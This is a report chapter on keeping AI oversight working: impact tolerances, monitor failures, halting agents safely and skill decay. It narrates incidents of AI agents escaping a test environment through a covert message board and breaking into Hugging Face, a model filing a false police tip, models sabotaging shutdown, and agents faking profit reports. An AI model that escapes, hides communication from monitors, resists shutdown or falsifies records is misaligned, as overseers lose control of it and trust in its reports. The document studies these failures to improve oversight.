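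In an earlier brochure, FEMA (2020) called the fourth phase reconstitution and described it as preparing to resume normal business. Reconstitution now means repairing sites, recovering records and replacing staff, and it runs in parallel with the four phases. FEMA recommends that the person managing it have no other continuity role. If an AI overseer did the same, the people handling current incident reports would not also rebuild the monitoring system.

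### What happened on 11 September 2001

The US government activated its continuity plans on 11 September 2001, probably for the first time. Richard Clarke, who was working in the White House that day, told ABC News that the entire programme took effect, although *Continuity of Government, United States* mentions only some parts of it. Helicopters carried the first officials out of Washington within hours, according to the press report *Shadow Government Is at Work in Secret*. ABC News' *'Shadow Government' Readies for Next 9/11* describes hundreds of middle managers leaving for bunkers, some of which had held food and communications gear since the Cold War. For many months, each department had to keep some senior staff at sites outside the capital.

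The evacuation went ahead even though civilian departments had seldom practised their plans and had neglected them since the Cold War. But getting officials to a bunker doesn't prove that their departments could still do their jobs. According to PA Times' *The Federal Continuity Crisis*, the attack showed that the continuity plans did not suit an attack of this kind and that vital information did not flow between the aviation authority, the Pentagon and the FBI. The three-team plan had assumed that officials would see a nuclear war coming, but they had no such warning on 11 September. *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)* (Petersen, 2005), a report to Congress, says that policymakers gave continuity planning new attention after the attack.

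Planning around functions makes it less important to predict what will cause a failure. An overseer could lose the ability to order a halt because its network is hacked, a court rules against it, or the only official who can sign the order falls ill. It needs that ability back just as quickly in each case, although the way to restore it may differ.

The method has critics in the White House, whose 2025 order seeks to simplify federal lists of functions, which it calls "overlapping and overbroad", and names six of them. The criticism is partly fair, because one of the eight national functions is to provide visible leadership and maintain public trust, and nobody could say how many hours the country can manage without that. An AI overseer should choose functions narrow enough that it can say how long each one can be interrupted.

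In its 2026 strategy, the White House also wants to spend according to risk instead of preparing for all hazards alike. It asks for realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This is a sensible way to divide money among familiar dangers such as floods and power cuts, but it is harder to apply to AI. The July attack on Hugging Face would have sounded fantastical not long before it happened. An overseer can use risk estimates to decide how much to spend on each function, but it shouldn't drop a function from the list just because it can't think of a likely way to lose it.

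### Impact tolerances in finance

Financial regulators start with the services customers need. Under the UK rules, as summarised in *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a bank must identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or most extensive disruption that would be tolerable. It must then map the resources behind each service and show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules are based on the assumption that systems will fail. Since the transition period ended in 2025, banks have had to meet their tolerances as well as plan for them.

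The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets similar requirements for financial firms' technology. It covers risk management, incident reporting, resilience testing and dependence on outside suppliers. It also provides for oversight of critical technology suppliers, since one supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once.

FEMA and the financial regulators both set a limit in advance, but the financial rules measure it by what reaches the customer. An AI overseer would benefit from a similar measure. It would count a halt as complete when the system stops, even if its lawyers might consider the halt complete once they have sent the order.

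"Severe but plausible" leaves a lot to judgment, and an organisation that writes its own scenarios may be tempted to pick ones it can survive. An AI overseer's scenarios could include losing the cloud account that runs its monitor, a developer withdrawing access, and an attack that takes the overseer and a developer offline on the same day. At least one scenario should be worse than anything that has happened.

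### The AI Resilience Framework

The AI Resilience Framework, which Shelby published in July 2026, is a way to bring AI into these rules. A bank can have an accurate, fair and well-documented AI model and still be in serious trouble if the model becomes unavailable and the bank has no other way to provide the service. The framework has five steps: mapping AI dependencies, sorting them, setting tolerances, arranging fallbacks and managing reliance on shared suppliers.

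Mapping means listing every AI component behind each important service. This can be difficult because a component may be buried in a product the firm bought for another reason. Strelczuk, in *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice*, advises continuity managers to begin by asking which critical services depend on AI, since asking whether the organisation uses AI reveals very little.

The firm then sorts the components in what Shelby calls the criticality-substitutability matrix. Criticality is how much the service would suffer if the component failed. Substitutability has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method within its tolerance, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative. Combining the two scales gives four tiers.

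| Tier | AI component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Seek assurance from the supplier, plan an exit, inform the board and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without it and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Contain it and make sure no critical service comes to depend on it |
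| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

A component that is degradable but not very critical has no explicit place among these tiers, though it presumably belongs in Tier 4.

A component's tier can change even if the AI doesn't. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its rule-based transaction-monitoring program with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the old program and has no other method, but in Tier 2 if the bank has kept the old program working. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot stays in Tier 2 only while the bank employs enough people to answer the calls. A fallback that is documented but not usable doesn't count. Several minor components can also add up to a major dependency if they all come from one supplier, so the framework's last step is to assess each supplier as a whole.

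The framework's most useful idea for AI oversight is that a tolerance should cover correctness as well as availability. Shelby imagines a credit-scoring model whose bank gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores become less accurate. A tolerance measured only in hours of outage would miss this failure. Shelby therefore wants firms to track changes in the model's inputs, check its outputs against cases with known answers, and decide in advance how many errors amount to a failure. Shelby concedes that this is much harder when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

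An AI overseer may also never learn which dangerous behaviour it missed, whereas a bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay. The overseer would therefore have to rely heavily on planted cases, which test only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Shelby proposed the framework for firms and has not tested it on regulators. It is built around UK and EU rules, and its examples are stylised. An overseer can still use the framework's questions, but the tiers rest on judgment, not on measurements of risk.

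### Both methods applied to an invented overseer

Suppose a national AI overseer settles on four essential functions: receiving incident reports from developers, judging whether a model is dangerous, ordering halts and informing the public. Guidance, research and the annual report can wait. The next table applies Shelby's framework to the four functions, with invented limits for correctness.

| Function | AI component | Tier | Has failed, even if it seems to work, when |
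|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving incident reports | A tool that sorts reports by urgency; clerks could do the same | 2 | The tool marks more than 1 in 50 planted urgent reports as routine |
| Judging a dangerous model | A model that searches test transcripts, which are too numerous for people to read | 1 | The search misses more than 1 in 20 planted examples of dangerous behaviour |
| Ordering a halt | None | None | Any copy of the system keeps running after the order |
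| Informing the public | A translation tool; several others would do | 4 | A wrong warning stays up for more than an hour |

Ordering a halt has no tier because it uses no AI, but it may be the most fragile of the four functions. It relies on an official's signature, a line of communication to the developer and the developer's own controls. Shelby's matrix would not cover any of these dependencies, but FEMA's inventory of staff, equipment, information, sites and outside partners would, so the overseer needs both methods.

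The loss model gives a rough way to choose the tolerances. If μ is the daily risk that a loss becomes irreversible, and the overseer accepts a chance p of that happening during any one failure, the tolerance T in days is

T = −ln(1 − p)/μ

For small values of p, this is close to p/μ. With p at 1%, it is about ten days for a slow danger (μ = 0.001) and about 2.4 hours for a fast one (μ = 0.1). The overseer doesn't know μ, but to protect against fast dangers it must regain its power to halt a system within hours, so it sets a limit of two hours.

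Each tolerance starts when the function fails, and the overseer divides that time among four steps: noticing the failure, deciding to use the fallback, starting it and confirming that it works.

| Function | Tolerance | Notice | Decide | Act | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving incident reports | 4 hours | 1 hour | 30 min | 90 min | 1 hour |
| Judging a dangerous model | 72 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | 36 hours | 8 hours |
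| Ordering a halt | 2 hours | 30 min | 15 min | 45 min | 30 min |
| Informing the public | 12 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours | 2 hours |

Now suppose the overseer tests its line to the developer only once a day, at 9 a.m. If the line fails at 9:05, nobody finds out for almost 24 hours. The other steps take another 90 minutes, so the overseer cannot order a halt for about 25 hours, more than 12 times the tolerance. If the danger is fast-moving, the chance of an irreversible loss rises from under 1% to about 10%. Even if the staff decided, acted and confirmed instantly, they would save only those 90 minutes. An automatic test every half hour would fix the problem, probably at little cost.

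A slow decision can do the same damage. If only the director may switch to the backup line and the director is on a nine-hour flight, the tolerance will run out long before the director lands. A passive trigger would let a duty officer switch as soon as the tests fail. To avoid false alarms, the overseer might require two failed tests in a row. With half-hourly tests, that could take an hour and the halt function would again exceed its two-hour tolerance, so the tests would have to run every 15 minutes.

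Outside suppliers can also delay recovery. Strelczuk warns that a recovery target may not hold once a service depends on a third party's ability to recover. If the overseer allowed 36 hours for restoring the transcript-searching model, but the supplier promises to restore it within 48, the overseer will need 84 hours instead of 72 to regain its ability to judge a dangerous model.

Even 72 hours looks far too long for a fast danger, because the chance of an irreversible loss in that time is about 26%. It is acceptable only if the overseer can halt a system before judging it. The law would have to allow a provisional halt based on an incident report alone, and some of those halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. Without that power, the two-hour tolerance for ordering a halt is of little use, since the overseer would have to wait three days to find out whether to order one.

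The four plans can also fail together even if each would have worked alone. Suppose one outage disables all four functions, and a single team restores them in order of urgency. The team restores the ability to order halts after two hours, as planned. It then needs three hours for incident reports and ten for public information, so these return five and 15 hours after the outage and miss their tolerances. This overseer needs a second team or must accept longer tolerances. FEMA similarly says that a primary function that bundles several mission functions can carry different risks from its parts, so it needs its own assessment.

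Finally, a fallback has to last. FEMA's 30-day minimum would be demanding for an overseer that replaces its sorting tool with clerks. If developers file 300 reports a day and a clerk can read 40, the overseer needs eight clerks on duty every day for a month. A plan that borrows eight people from other departments for a weekend would meet the four-hour tolerance but leave no one to read the reports on Monday.

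## Noticing that oversight has failed and stopping the system safely

A tolerance starts when a function fails, so an overseer can exceed it before anyone notices. In July 2026 OpenAI took 12 days to find out that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet. Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. No fallback could have met a two-hour tolerance in either case. Once an overseer notices a failure, it still has to stop the system safely.

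### Why oversight failures are often silent

A broken monitor looks the same as a monitor with nothing to report, because neither raises an alert, so staff will usually assume that the system is working properly. In 2017, investigators found malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, the devices meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. Perez recounts that they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

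A working monitor can also fail to check the right records. Anthropic used an AI agent in its first search for break-ins by Claude, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Some failures develop too gradually for any single step to reveal them. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so a reviewer who judges each step separately would approve them all. A monitor that tracks where the steps are heading can notice the drift. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

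A flaw that a monitor shares with the system it watches would also trigger no alert. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. Many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but the companies can't easily rule it out with the same kind of monitor that missed the known cases. AISI found in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor, which adds to the problem.

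### How long random checking takes

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which breaks its rules, and a reviewer reads a random 1% of the actions and recognizes any violation among them. The reviewer has a 1% chance of seeing the violation each day, so catching the first one takes 100 days on average. By then the agent has broken its rules about 100 times. If the reviewer reads 10% of the actions, the average falls to ten days.

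The next table adds the chance that the loss becomes irreversible before the reviewer finds anything, for the slow danger (μ = 0.001 a day) and the fast danger (μ = 0.1 a day) from the loss model.

| Share read | Actions read per day | Average delay | Delay exceeded one time in 20 | Irreversible loss first, slow danger | Irreversible loss first, fast danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 days | 298 days | 9% | 91% |
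| 10% | 1,000 | 10 days | 28 days | 1% | 51% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 day | None | 0.1% | 10% |

Reading ten times as much nearly removes the slow danger, but the fast one still has about a 50% chance of causing irreversible loss. That chance remains 10% even when a reviewer reads everything at the end of each day, so somebody has to check the riskiest actions before they take effect.

Real reviewers do worse, and one who recognises only half of the violations needs 200 days on average at the 1% rate. The calculation also assumes that the agent breaks its rules every day. If it does so only once, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including the violation, however long the reviewer keeps reading. Random sampling is therefore better at finding repeated violations, and it would probably have missed a single false police tip.

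A filter can help a reviewer find violations much sooner without more reading. If it picks out 100 suspicious actions a day and includes the violation four times out of five, the average delay is 1.25 days. But the filter can also fail silently, and if it never flags this kind of violation, the reviewer will never see one. An overseer should therefore spend part of its reading time on a random sample of all actions, which will eventually include repeated violations that the filter misses.

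### Signals that do not depend on the usual overseer

The sample should come from a source that the agent and its usual monitor don't control. A bank's payment records or a network gateway's records can reveal actions missing from the agent's own log. If the gateway counted 10,000 connections and the agent's log contains 9,990, someone should investigate the other ten, even if every logged action looks harmless. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway.

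Overseers can also test whether the monitor still works. An automatic signal every few minutes shows that it is running, and a missing signal is treated as an alarm. Testers have to plant examples of dangerous behaviour to find out whether the monitor recognises them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 20 violations, it must catch 59 planted cases out of 59. An overseer that plants one a week would need more than a year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The test should also confirm that the alert reaches a person who can order a halt, and that this person reads it.

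Outsiders sometimes notice what the overseer has missed, as Hugging Face did in July. They are most likely to notice damage to their own systems, and they may not know whom to tell. The agencies' guidance therefore asks developers to set up reporting channels for affected outsiders. Preparing for an outside review can help even before the review begins, as when Anthropic assembled its files for METR.

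Near-misses are useful because they happen more often than accidents and do less harm. Hoefer points out that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. After its summer incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the monitors found several errors in the set-up of its test environments, which models had used without compromising any outside system. Nobody would have complained about these errors, so the company could find them only by looking.

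### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and Hugging Face both helped discover the July attack, and OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch it. The agents left one another messages on a shared internal service for downloading software and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they stopped |
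|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access | No halt reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network | Nothing; staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded the shared service | The service, and the agents' credentials for it |
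| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The intrusion, which Hugging Face had already ended |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | The hacking tests, then most of the agents' network access |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI's investigators followed up | All work with the model family, including a version they found only on 29 July |

In June the responders worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages and reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

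The alert on 19 July came from a separate series of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it heard that the credentials had already been cancelled. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face.

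OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Outsiders have not been able to examine this closely. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June, and of the shutdowns afterwards, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

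### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic itself discovered the actions it disclosed on 9 October, but it did so late. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. It came across a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

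Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until then. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also meant that no detective could follow up the tip and discover where it came from.

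The visa applications had a similar delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one of the 20 applications in May and the other 19 in August. If someone had caught the first, Anthropic would have had about three months to prevent the rest. Because one stray form is easy to dismiss, near-misses need a procedure that doesn't depend on how serious they look.

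Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just the two tests, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It said that access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". This was sensible because cutting off access also protects against misbehaviour that the monitors don't recognise yet. The drawback is that tests without the internet reveal less about how a model behaves when it has access.

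### Why noticing does not always lead to a stop

On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew enough to stop the test but decided not to. Perez calls this a decision failure and compares it to landing a plane. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time. People may not press even a plain red stop button. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. One case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but reminding people that they may stop a machine takes little effort.

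Perez studied how often anyone stops an AI system that does harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method, and two language models from rival companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm and what, if anything, had stopped the system. A stop could be an automatic cutoff, a decision by a company, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order or a government order. If there was no stop, the models judged whether one would have been feasible and what was missing.

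Perez fixed these questions before the models started. After looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents, Perez wrote the rules for settling them, then applied those rules to the whole set. Perez also decided the hard cases personally.

Perez excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually have stepped in, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles and robots, the technical means to step in were mostly missing. More autonomous systems were stopped more often.

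The 80% figure covers only incidents that became public. If an operator halts an agent before it does harm, there is usually nothing to report, so the database probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. The database also leaves out every failure that nobody noticed. The two models may have made the same mistakes, which their agreement would not reveal. Few of the incidents involved agents, so the figure is weak evidence about how often operators manage to stop the agents of 2026.

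### Where to halt an agent, and what keeps running

Perez distinguishes an AI model from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends it. That program is ordinary software, so people can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

Asking the model to stop is much less reliable. In more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite instructions to allow it. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was moved to a place where they should have given it higher priority. These test situations were contrived, but in a more realistic set, models still resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, which is far too often for a safety mechanism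 to fail.

An agent's work is usually spread over several companies' systems. The developer, the business that uses the agent and the cloud provider can each stop only part of it. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain a way to stop the work at each point where a halt is possible. The table lists some common halts and their gaps.

| Halt | What it stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
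| Ending the agent's run | New requests from that agent | Other agents, scheduled tasks and messages already sent |
| Revoking its credentials | Its use of those accounts | The agent itself, and any other keys it has copied or made |
| Cutting its network access | New contact with the outside | Work inside the environment, and programs it has left elsewhere |
| Switching off the computers | Everything on those machines | Copies and programs on other companies' machines |
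| Locking away the model's weights | New copies from that store | Copies already running or stolen |

OpenAI needed most of these. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six software containers that agents had created, closed 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They then blocked the test environment's outgoing connections. Three days later they reported shutting down all work with the model family and locking its weights, but they overlooked one little-used version for another six days. An inventory of every running copy, made before the incident, would have helped them find it sooner.

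During the attack, the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping every agent at OpenAI would have cut off the commands but left the program in place, and only Hugging Face could remove it. A developer that halts an agent should therefore quickly warn everyone whose systems the agent may have reached.

The order of the halts also matters. If an agent is attacking outsiders, cutting its network access first protects them and preserves its working memory for investigators. Switching off the computers first would protect outsiders just as well but could erase that memory.

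### What makes a halt recoverable

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that lawmakers rarely define such a state. For recovery, a safe state has to be one in which the halted system does no further harm and the evidence and records needed to recover are intact.

A system can stop and still be unsafe. In July 2013 an unattended train in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, began to roll and derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains, such as locking the cab. OpenAI had a comparable problem on 19 July, when agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. The keys were dangerous whether or not the agents that made them were still running.

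Responders in a hurry to wipe infected machines can destroy evidence of what the agent did and whom else it attacked, so they should copy the disks and logs first. OpenAI preserved files from an outside account the agents were using, and the Hugging Face credentials it found among them helped to identify the victim. Responders should also guard preserved files, because they may contain working passwords.

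Logs are useful only if the agent couldn't have changed them. In an experiment that Perez describes, AI agents working in finance and threatened with dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned. An agent with administrator rights on a machine could tamper with the logs stored there in the same way. Each log entry should instead go straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent edit or delete old ones.

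Investigators also need the model's weights kept so they can rerun the model and study why it misbehaved. But if the weights stay where they were, someone could restart the model by mistake. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys.

Finally, recovery needs copies of any records the agent could have altered, made before it altered them. The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the further back these copies must go. If an organisation keeps backups for 30 days and takes 100 days to notice a violation, every backup may already be corrupt. A reviewer who reads 1% of actions will take more than 298 days to notice a violation one time in 20, so the organisation should keep some backups for at least ten months. Reading 10% cuts this to about a month. Storage is usually cheaper than reviewers, so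 keeping backups for longer is worth the money even for an organisation that can't afford enough reviewers to notice failures sooner.

### Delaying actions that nobody can undo

An action that takes effect immediately may leave nothing to recover. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Reversing trades is slow, expensive and never complete. The remedy is delayed finality, which means holding an irreversible action for a fixed time so that someone can cancel it.

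The delay is useful only if someone checks the action before the delay ends. If reviewers check a random 1% of actions, a harmful payment has a 1% chance of being checked whether it waits for an hour or a week. But if 50 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, a perfect reviewer who reads all 50 during the delay catches every violation among them before it takes effect, and reads half as many actions as a 1% sample would contain.

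The hard part is deciding which actions belong on the list. The agent should not decide this, since it could label a payment as routine. Lists written in advance also have gaps. For example, the instructions for the July test covered purchases and logins but not a police tip form. A safer rule is to hold anything that leaves the test environment unless someone has approved that type of action. Anthropic has since built an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The check is faster than a human reviewer, but it won't stop an escape attempt or internet access that it fails to detect.

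Delays can also cause harm. An hour's wait is acceptable for a visa form, but it could ruin a trade whose price changes within seconds, or kill a patient if the agent is ordering emergency medicine. In such cases, the overseer can instead limit the size of each action, or have the agent prepare the action and a person carry it out.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause an explosion, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Standards for industrial machinery likewise distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. On a railway, stopping one train affects those behind it, so controllers have to coordinate the stop.

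An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some patients in neither the old system nor the new. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. The agent has to be stopped, but the plants would need days to recover, and people would have no other water in the meantime. If an essential service depends on an agent, the overseer should have a replacement ready before it needs to stop the agent. Until a replacement is ready, it may be safer to take away the agent's riskiest permissions and keep it running under close watch.

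A stop order can also be an attack. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. The stop mechanism therefore has to check who is giving the order, and a halt should never delete anything.

Because of these dangers, it makes sense to plan how to halt each system in advance, when there is more time to work out the safe order than during an incident. The dangers are a weak reason to delay stopping a system that nobody relies on. For example, the test that OpenAI's staff left running on 27 June served no customers, and the company would have lost some research time by stopping it.

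## Keeping overseers able to work without the AI or its developer

An overseer will hesitate to halt an AI system that it needs for its own work. Perez recounts that the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and that the company took until 1 July to restore them fully. An overseer that used one of them to search transcripts would have lost that search tool for 19 days. If the overseer had found a dangerous flaw in the model, it would have had to choose between leaving the model running and losing the tool. To avoid that choice, it needs independent capacity, meaning staff, skills, tools, records and computing power that still work when it cannot rely on the AI, the developer or its own usual arrangements.

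### What has to be independent, and of what

Independent capacity has seven parts, and each can depend on the AI or its developer in a different way.

| Part | What it must not depend on | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | The AI tool they usually use; the developer as a present or future employer | They can't judge a case unaided, or they soften a finding to protect a job |
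| Evaluation tools | The model under test; software the developer can change or switch off | The tool stops working, or shares the model's flaws |
| Computing power | The developer's machines; the cloud account that runs the overseen system | One outage or hijacked account stops both |
| Access to models | The developer's goodwill | The developer withdraws access during a dispute |
| Records | The agent's own log; storage that only the developer controls | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |
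| Communications | Any network the agent may have entered | The agent reads or blocks the order to halt it |
| Funding | Payments the developer can withhold; a single yearly vote | The overseer closes just when it has work to do |

Some of these measures need few resources. AISI's testing software is already public, so another body could use it now. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. This takes little more than storage and a few days' work a year.

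Access to models is much harder. To run a model without the developer's help, an overseer needs its weights, but every extra copy makes theft more likely. A legal right to test the model on the developer's machines avoids that risk, but is no use if those machines are down or the developer refuses to comply. For the most dangerous models, a sealed copy may be worth keeping in a secure government facility for use only in an emergency. An overseer can order a halt without the weights, however, so it should secure its communications first.

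Backup communications are of little use if they depend on the same network as the main ones. On 13 November 2026, a router that a contractor was replacing flooded the US air traffic network with data, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the country for over four hours. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network. Officials have not linked the failure to AI, but people overseeing an AI would have the same weakness if their emergency telephones used the same internet connection as their email.

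### How skills decay when a machine does the work

An organisation's staff can lose their skills while still in their jobs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants where a computer does the work and operators step in only if it fails. Operators who mostly watch lose the fine control they once had, and they struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before taking control to develop this, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

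Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never have. The same could quickly happen to people who oversee AI. An analyst who joins in 2027 may only ever approve a model's summaries, without the practice that a colleague hired in 2023 may have had in reading thousands of transcripts unaided.

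Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that is impractical, having them practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get so little practice from real failures. *Ironies of Automation* doesn't measure how fast skills decay, but later experiments on pilots and doctors give some idea.

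In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, but cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

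A larger experiment was less reassuring about hand-flying skills. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from raw instrument readings. Recent practice predicted the pilots' precision significantly better than total flying experience did. This may be compatible with Casner's result, since a landing approach demands very fine control and Casner's 16 pilots were too few to reveal a modest decline. An AI overseer's work is almost entirely mental, so the decline Casner found on mental tasks is more worrying. *Flying the Needles* suggests that a long career may not make up for an overseer's lack of recent practice.

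The Flight Safety Foundation describes another study, in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled. When they flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, they performed all five below the level required for US airline pilot certification. An overseer that asks its analysts whether they could manage without AI will probably get an overly optimistic answer, so it has to test them.

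The best-known evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations from the three months before it arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

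Something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the earlier or later period, so the patients differed, though the result held after adjustment for age and sex. The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if the centres had never installed the tool. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, a pattern chance alone would tend to produce. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

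A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. This trial also has weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, and the group had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

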